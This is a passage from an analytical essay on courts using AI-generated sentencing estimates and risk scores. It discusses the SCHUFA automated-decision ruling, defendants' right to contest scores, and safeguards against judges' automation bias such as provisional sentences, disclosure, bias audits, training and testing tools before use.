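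The stray sentence is ambiguous. "Re-edited" suggests that an earlier version existed, and the judge might have written it himself and asked only for a tidier one. Or he might have asked the chatbot to reject the challenges and then remove its invented citations. The highest court was right that the sentence doesn't prove delegation. But if judges never have to disclose what they asked, a defendant will rarely be able to prove delegation.

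The two final rulings conflict less than they seem to. An appeal court can correct a badly reasoned conviction, so it does not need to consider how the judge wrote the decision. Sheehan could not correct the arbitrator's errors of law, so the procedure was the only protection the parties had left. He noted that an ordinary appeal might end differently.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law offers another way to draw the line. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered the role of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA sold the score, but a bank refused the loan, so SCHUFA could seem to have made no decision.

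The court disagreed. It accepted the German court's description that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score counts as an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by calling the score mere preparation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the person affected doesn't have to invoke it. According to Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption applied.

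The ruling does not directly govern sentencing, since its wording covers credit agencies and contracts, and a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal prosecutions. Its reasoning could still apply to courts, because it depends on what happens in practice and not on who formally decides. By that test, the American risk tools' recommendations would probably not count as decisions. The judge in the Wisconsin trial imposed cash bail in only about half of the cases where the PSA recommended it, and Virginia's judges followed 44 percent of recommendations for an alternative punishment. If a court's judges adopted a calculator's figure in 98 cases out of 100, that figure could count as a decision even if it were formally advisory.

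A high rate of agreement between SCHUFA's scores and the bank's decisions doesn't prove that the scores influenced the bank, which might have refused the same people without them. This matters less to an applicant than to a researcher, because if a low score nearly always comes with a refusal, the applicant needs a chance to contest the score.

### Answering a number

A defendant can't contest an estimate he doesn't know about. Loomis received the same COMPAS report as the judge, but defendants in Shanghai often don't learn that the prosecutor has used the 206 system. The ruling in Chubut would let a judge keep a chatbot's advice secret as part of her deliberation. This makes sense for help with grammar, but much less for a figure such as "eight months", which is closer to evidence about how long the sentence should be than to a private thought.

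American law already has a principle that could apply. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential part of the presentence report. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside, and the main opinion held that due process forbids a death sentence based on information the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain". The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished Loomis's case from *Gardner* because Loomis had seen his scores and the 21 questions and answers in the report.

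Seeing the answers is useful, but less so without the formula. Suppose Harris missed his court date because he was in hospital, and the judge agrees that it shouldn't count. With the PSA, his lawyer can show that his points for missing court fall from 3 to 1 and his points for a new arrest from 4 to 3. With COMPAS, the lawyer could have a wrong answer corrected but couldn't work out how much the score should change or argue that the formula gives the fact too much weight.

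Companies keep formulas secret to stop competitors from copying them. A court could protect that interest by letting an independent expert inspect the formula in confidence. It could also demand proof of accuracy, since forecasts can be checked against what happened without the formula. In 2010 California's prison department reported that COMPAS's general reoffending scale met the usual standard of accuracy but its violence scale did not. That finding would have been a useful argument for Loomis, who scored high on both. But such a test shows how well a tool works on average, and a defendant may still need the formula to show why the tool is wrong about him.

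A lawyer can also ask which cases a suggested sentence is based on. If the calculator gives Harris three months, she should point out that its designers used only cases that ended in prison, while 70 of the 100 people with his offence and record got a fine. She can then mention his treatment, which the tool doesn't record. She should probably propose the fine before criticising the three months, because the defence's own figure had a strong effect in the manslaughter experiment, and a long argument about three months keeps that number in the judge's mind.

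## Safeguards in court practice and whether they work

Courts have adopted or considered several safeguards against over-reliance on AI-generated estimates. One is disclosure to the defence, because a lawyer cannot answer an estimate she has not seen. Others have the judge form a view before seeing the estimate, change how the estimate is displayed, or keep it out of court altogether. Researchers have rarely compared judges who had a safeguard with judges who did not, so much of the evidence comes from medicine or from experiments designed for other purposes.

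### What the rules say about estimates

In December 2025, UNESCO released guidelines for courts that set out 15 principles (Rath, 2025) and put human judgment at the centre of judicial decisions (CADE, *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*). The same month, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) published more detailed guidance, *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025).

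Judges in England and Wales have the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated 8 October. EIN, a legal information website, reproduces a version dated 31 October. Ireland's judges received similar advice, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI ‘red flags’ for judges* (2025) summarises. In the United States, the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, which is linked to the National Center for State Courts, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk in *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025).

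The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, treats as high-risk any AI system meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use by then is generally exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly, but a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

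| Rules | Force | What they mean for estimates |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Advisory | Human judgment stays at the centre, with meaningful oversight |
| CEPEJ | Advisory | AI output never binds a judge, who need not justify departing from it |
| England and Wales | Guidance | Nothing on suggested sentences; advises against public chatbots for legal analysis |
| Ireland | Guidance | Advises against public AI tools for legal analysis |
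| AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts | Advisory | Predicting reoffending is high risk; automating decisions on incarceration is unacceptable |
| EU AI Act | Binding | High-risk; the people overseeing a system must stay aware of automation bias |

Most of these texts deal with language models, and their drafters worried more about invented cases than about numerical estimates. When CEPEJ surveyed European states in October 2025, 46 percent of the 33 that replied said their courts used generative AI. None mentioned using it to produce numerical estimates of legal outcomes.

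### Deciding first

If a judge writes down her proposed sentence before she sees the AI-generated estimate, the estimate cannot influence her first reading of the file.

1. The judge reads the file. The software has already calculated three months but does not display it.
2. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer speak, and the judge learns that Harris has entered treatment.
3. The judge enters a provisional sentence of one month in prison and the facts that mattered most to her. The software records the time and locks the entry.
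4. The estimate appears on the judge's screen and on both lawyers' screens, with the number and type of cases behind it.
5. Each lawyer responds to it.
6. The judge settles on two months, notes what changed her mind and passes sentence.

The court can now calculate the weight of advice as (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. It should count changes in the type of sentence separately, because a change from a fine to a month in prison matters more to Harris than a change from one month to two. If the court counted a fine as zero months, it would treat both changes as the same size.

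A single weight of advice is not very informative, and a simple average of many can mislead. Suppose a judge first chooses 11 months, sees an estimate of 12 and then imposes 14 because a lawyer has pointed out an injury. Her weight of advice is 3. In another case she moves from 10 months to 12 after seeing an estimate of 30, which gives a weight of 0.1. The average is 1.55, which suggests that she overshoots the tool's advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers often cut such values back to between 0 and 1, which can hide the strength of the effect. A more reliable method is to divide the total movement towards the estimates by the total distance to them, which here gives (3 + 2) / (1 + 20), or about 0.24.

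Some of that movement may come from the lawyers' replies or from second thoughts. To find out how much, the court could withhold the estimate in a random tenth of cases and ask the judge to reconsider anyway. If judges move 2 months towards the estimate when they see it and half a month when they don't, the estimate accounts for the other 1.5 months.

Some evidence suggests that people rely less on advice if they decide before seeing it. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, people made their own forecast first and mostly trusted it more than the advice. But every participant forecast first, so the experiment cannot show whether the order made the difference.

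In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its findings from the start, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

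If judges behave the same way, deciding before they see an estimate will protect them from bad estimates but also reduce how much they benefit from good ones. That makes it a good safeguard for a calculator whose designers used only prison sentences, but a less useful one for a risk score that forecasts better than the judge does.

The radiologists who answered first did not take longer overall, although a judge who has to record her reasons probably would. For a judge in Shenzhen with 744 cases a year, five extra minutes per case would add up to 62 hours a year, or about eight working days. A court could limit the extra time by requiring a provisional sentence only where prison is a real possibility, or in a random sample of cases.

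A judge's attachment to her first view is harder to deal with. Once she has committed to one month, she may defend it against a sound estimate, and her own number can become an anchor. She will probably defend it harder if others can see it. If Harris could read on appeal that she had first thought one month was enough, he would have an obvious complaint about the second month, and judges would soon learn to enter high provisional figures or make them match their final ones. The court could show the provisional entries only to a research unit, but Harris would then lose the best evidence that the AI estimate had lengthened his sentence.

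CEPEJ recommends that judges should not have to do anything to activate an AI system, because procedural law should settle in advance when courts use it. This could prevent judges from forming their own view before they see the AI's estimate, if the estimate appears as soon as they open the file. The law can avoid this problem by making the estimate appear only after the judge has chosen a provisional sentence.

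### Showing the spread and the gaps

A court can also change what the judge sees. An estimate of "three months" might be the average of 30 prison sentences, 18 of one month and 12 of six. Nobody in that group got three months, and another 70 people with the same offence and record paid a fine. A better display would show all 100 outcomes and include a note that the database does not record treatment.

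This would correct the fault critics found in the US Sentencing Commission's default figures, because a judge who sees 70 fines can't mistake prison for the usual sentence. It would also show her how widely sentences vary, and so how much weight the average deserves.

However, showing judges a wide range of past sentences may make their own sentences vary more. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's manslaughter experiment, sentences varied more when the two lawyers' demands were further apart. A display that gives only the lowest and highest past sentences might similarly pull some judges toward the lowest and others toward the highest. Showing how many people received each sentence should reduce this risk, because judges can see that the extremes are rare.

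The choice of examples needs the same care, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment, lists of harsh judgments and lists of lenient ones from the same search led to different sentences. Software that shows six judgments could pick them from across the range of sentences and display how many others it found.

These experiments used lawyers' demands and lists of cases, so they are indirect evidence about statistical displays. A court could test a display by randomly assigning judges to see either the average sentence or the full distribution of sentences from the same cases. If the distribution helps, judges who see it should follow the average closely when past sentences cluster together and less closely when they are scattered.

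### Reasons for following and for departing

If judges must give reasons only when they depart from an estimate, as many courts would naturally require, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice, as it is for Chinese judges who want to avoid a deviation alert. A judge who thinks two months is slightly better for Harris than the calculator's three may impose three just to save half an hour of writing.

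Virginia's figures fit this account. Judges there followed the sentencing guidelines far more often than the risk tool's recommendations, and they had to give written reasons only when they departed from the guidelines. The guidelines also have more authority than the tool, so the duty to give reasons may explain only part of the gap.

Under guidelines from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), nobody may require judges to justify departing from an AI's suggestion, and system designers should remove any mechanism that pressures judges to do so. Judges still give reasons for their sentences, as they would without the tool, whether or not they follow its suggestion.

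Another way to remove the imbalance is to require reasons for following the estimate as well. Agreeing then takes as much work as disagreeing, but the judge also has to think about the number, and in Englich's account of anchoring, looking for facts that support a number strengthens its influence. The wording of the requirement therefore matters. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price had less influence on experts who first had to give reasons against it.

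A court could borrow this idea by asking the judge which facts the estimate leaves out and why it might be too high or too low. For Harris, the judge would have to write that the calculator ignores treatment and fines. If the form asks only whether she has considered the estimate, she can paste in the same sentence every time. Judges may start giving stock answers even to a good question after a few months, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon won't detect that.

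### Warnings and training

Written warnings are easy to issue, which is probably why courts like them. But in the anchoring experiments, German judges were influenced by numbers they knew were random, and American judges by numbers they were legally required to ignore. Both groups had a clearer warning than most software users will get.

Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS also don't tell the judge how far to adjust the score. A judge who reads that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high still doesn't know whether to lower a score of 8 to 7, to 5 or not at all. She may feel that having read the warning is enough. A statement such as "Seven in ten comparable offenders paid a fine" is more useful, because it gives her the missing fact and the direction of the error.

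The guidance for judges in England and Wales warns at length about invented cases and biased training data, but it does not mention people's tendency to over-rely on a machine. The EU AI Act does mention it, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for deciding whether an overseer recognises automation bias, and expects that checking compliance will be complex. Even a judge who understands automation bias can still accept a wrong score when tired.

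Training could do more than a warning, but few judges have had any. In UNESCO's 2024 survey of people who work in judicial systems, reported by HackerNoon, 44 percent had used AI tools at work, but only 9 percent had received any training or information about them. The JudgeGPT course in Pakistan steered judges towards safer tasks, but the trial of the course did not measure whether they caught the tool's mistakes.

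CEPEJ recommends training judges to take a critical, "even dissenting", attitude to AI. This would help a judge who accepts every estimate. But Guo and colleagues' analysis suggests that people often follow advice roughly as much as they should, but on the wrong occasions. A judge who becomes more suspicious of all estimates will also reject more good ones.

Practice with feedback would address this better. A trainer could give judges 20 old files with printouts, five of which contain a planted error, such as two kilograms of cocaine instead of two grams. A judge who rejects all 20 printouts catches every error but also rejects 15 sound printouts, so the trainer should count both missed errors and wrong rejections. Repeating the exercise with new files six months later would show whether judges had retained what they learned.

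Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt surer while using it relied on it more. A judge who says she is comfortable with a tool may therefore rely on it either more or less than her colleagues do.

### Telling the parties

To work as a safeguard, disclosure has to reach someone with a reason to look for faults. CEPEJ says parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales that they have no general duty to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. In Ireland, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*, judicial assistants must tell their supervising judge when they use generative AI. This helps the judge check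 their work but doesn't help a defendant who isn't told.

The usefulness of disclosure depends on its timing and detail. If Harris's lawyer learns about the estimate before sentencing, she can correct the record of the missed court date or propose a fine, but if she learns about it from the judgment, she has to appeal. She also needs the figure, the facts that went into it and a description of the cases behind it, because a note that "the court used AI" gives her nothing to correct.

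The manslaughter experiment offers some support for letting the defence respond, because the defence's own figure had a strong effect. But no one in that experiment was responding to a machine, and the defence lawyers had enough time. A public defender with ten minutes per client doesn't have time to audit a calculator. Wu and Lin propose giving defence lawyers in China access to the same tools as prosecutors, so that they could enter the corrected facts and show the court how the result changes.

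The drawback is that discussion of the estimate may take up too much of the hearing. If both lawyers spend their time arguing over the three months, they have less time to discuss Harris's treatment. Letting each side speak about the case before the estimate appears, as in the hearing above, reduces this problem.

### Checking agreement by group

A court can monitor how often its decisions match a tool's advice overall and still miss selective adherence. Suppose the tool gives lenient advice about 100 white and 100 Black defendants and harsh advice about another 100 of each.

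| Tool's advice | Followed for white defendants | Followed for Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Harsh | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| **All** | **110 of 200** | **110 of 200** |

Judges followed the tool's advice 55 percent of the time for both groups, but Black defendants fared worse both when the advice was lenient and when it was harsh. The court would notice this disparity only if it examined lenient and harsh advice separately.

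CEPEJ recommends periodic bias audits of the software, including tests that change a person's group and keep the other facts the same. These audits are worth doing, but the software in this example could pass every one of them. The difference arises later, when judges follow the software's answer for some people and not for others.

Group checks also have limits, because the gap in the table might reflect facts that the judges knew but that are missing from the data. With 100 cases in each cell, the 15-point gap for lenient advice has a margin of error of about 14 points, so one judge's record will seldom be conclusive. A court should also compare defendants before the same judge, so that differences between counties don't distort the result.

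The check would be more precise if judges recorded a provisional sentence before seeing the estimate. If provisional sentences were similar for similar Black and white defendants, but judges then moved further towards lenient estimates when the defendant was white, the court would know that the disparity arises when judges respond to the estimate.

### Testing a tool before use

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts wants courts to test AI tools before adopting them, against answers that several legal professionals have checked, and to keep testing them afterwards. This works well for questions such as whether a statute is still in force, but less well for suggested prison sentences, because experts can say only what they would impose, and judges given identical files have disagreed by years.

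A court can still test whether a tool responds to the relevant facts. For example, the suggested sentence should rise if two grams of cocaine is changed to two kilograms, but not if Harris's name is changed. Asking the same question 50 times shows how much the answer varies by chance.

*Judge Dread?* (Suttle 2026) describes a more demanding test of language models. Suttle and David Lillis took the facts of appeals in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States that had split real judges. Four models of differing quality wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. The researchers randomised which model argued which side, so a model that kept winning must have won because of its arguments rather than stronger cases.

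In 24,000 runs of the procedure, with 20 models or set-ups as judges, every one favoured some advocates over others. The stronger advocate in a typical pairing won 58 to 71 percent of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 percent to over 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. If a human judge asks such a model which party has the better argument, the answer may depend partly on who could afford the better lawyer.

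Split appeals are close by definition, so persuasion could matter more than it would in an easy case. The study did not test human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade. The gap between 63 and 90 percent is still large enough to be useful to a court choosing between models.

Testing the software alone is not enough, because its effect also depends on how judges use it. Judges can do harm by following an accurate tool in the wrong cases, while a mediocre tool may do little damage if it is mostly ignored. In medicine, a meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 percent. CEPEJ recommends introducing AI in phases, comparing work with and without it, checking decisions for bias, and keeping the ability to return to the old process. The American pilot that put sentencing statistics into presentence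 reports in randomly chosen districts is a good model, but if the results take years, many defendants will have been exposed to the tool by then.

In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure, judiciary-controlled environment where judges could test the most advanced models. They think judges now face an unsatisfactory choice of AI tools. They open with an experiment by Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, who gave Claude Opus 4 the papers from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average advocate there, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question.

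A court-run test environment would let judges learn the strengths and weaknesses of AI estimates without sending confidential files to a company or risking a live case. Courts could also use it to run the experiments they most need, by loading closed cases, planting errors in some estimates, and varying whether judges decide before seeing the estimate. But judges who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual, so good results would justify a trial in real cases rather than immediate adoption everywhere.

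### Forbidding some uses

The consortium's highest level of risk covers uses that are unacceptable even with human oversight, including automated decisions about incarceration. It also covers any case where an AI's first draft or assessment could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". The next level down, high risk, permits predictions of reoffending at sentencing as long as a person makes the decision.

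These two levels are hard to separate. If even a roll of the dice can shift a sentence, a calculator's figure can certainly do so without the judge noticing. Read strictly, the rule would forbid sentencing calculators and perhaps the risk scores that the consortium allows. The word "improperly" permits a narrower reading, since a sound estimate may influence a judge properly. But a court would then have to know how much influence the estimate should have before it could apply the rule.

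CEPEJ's guidance has a similar problem. It limits generative AI to technical support in any matter that could deprive someone of liberty, but it also calls for clear explanations of AI recommendations affecting liberty and for systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. A tool that recommends such alternatives goes beyond technical support. It is also built to favor them, which many people may welcome, but the judge and the prosecutor should know about it.

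Other bans cover less than they appear to. Guidance in England and Wales and in Ireland advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, but it concerns public tools, so it would not stop a court from adopting an official calculator. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that the California Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to bar judges from delegating decision-making authority to AI. The bill would probably not apply to a judge who moves halfway towards an AI's figure, because the judge would still be making the decision.

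The main argument against strict limits is that they preserve the erratic decisions judges already make. A ban does not help a defendant assigned to the harshest judge, and it rules out estimates that can improve sentences overall even when they are somewhat inaccurate.

The argument is strong against a ban on all estimates, but it assumes that the tool's error is tolerable, and nobody can measure that error for a suggested sentence. Courts can also reduce noise in other ways. If two judges decided independently and the court averaged their sentences, the variance would fall by half without introducing an error shared by every court. This would take twice as much judicial time. A published guideline could reduce noise without the extra time, and the parties could argue about how it applies. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for a secret figure of unknown quality and weakest for statistics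 that both sides can examine.

The R Street Institute objects to bans mainly because courts are short-staffed. It reports that 68 percent of state courts had staff shortages in the past year and that 70 percent forbid employees to use AI for court business. Shortages delay trials and keep people in jail while they wait. That is a good reason to allow AI transcription and summaries, but judges do not need AI to suggest sentences in order to clear paperwork. Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez, two federal judges whom the institute describes as early adopters, use AI for case records and hearing questions but not for decisions such as bail and custody.

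### The judge's final say

Almost every set of rules relies on the principle that the judge decides. A judge who can reject an estimate can better protect the defendant than one who can't, and the judge in the Wisconsin trial often did reject them. But this power protects defendants only when the judge has enough time, information and freedom to use it.

The easiest safeguard to check is whether judges have enough time to review each case. A judge with 30 cases in a five-hour session has ten minutes for each. If reading a file takes 20 minutes, she must either skip part of it or rely on someone else's summary, so she approves a decision without fully reviewing the file herself. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents", which demands more than keeping a human in charge. A court that adopts this rule has to schedule few enough cases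 for judges to follow it.

The judge also needs to know what the estimate is based on. If she sees only "three months", she can disagree by instinct but can't tell whether the calculator counted fines. The EU AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively (*Article 14*), and it requires the organisations that use them to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a court, that should mean access to the inputs and to someone who can explain the method.

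A judge's freedom to disagree with AI output depends on what happens to her afterwards. A rule that the output is never binding does little to protect that freedom if her court ranks judges by how often they depart from it. CEPEJ would let judges opt out of receiving suggestions altogether, which is the strongest protection available. The drawback is that unusually harsh judges may be both the most likely to opt out and the ones whose sentences an estimate would most improve.

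The American Arbitration Association's AI system shows how small the human role can become. The association's president says the award belongs to the human arbitrator. Its chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, says the concept is to "let the AI lead", with the person there to "review and validate" the output. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an arbitrator may have full authority over an award and still do little of the thinking behind it.

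A court could use its own logs to check whether judges review estimates before approving them. A judge who approved an estimate 40 seconds after opening a 200-page file did not meaningfully exercise her final say. An hour spent on the file would be harder to interpret, because she may have thought the case through or only looked for support for the estimate at the top of the screen.
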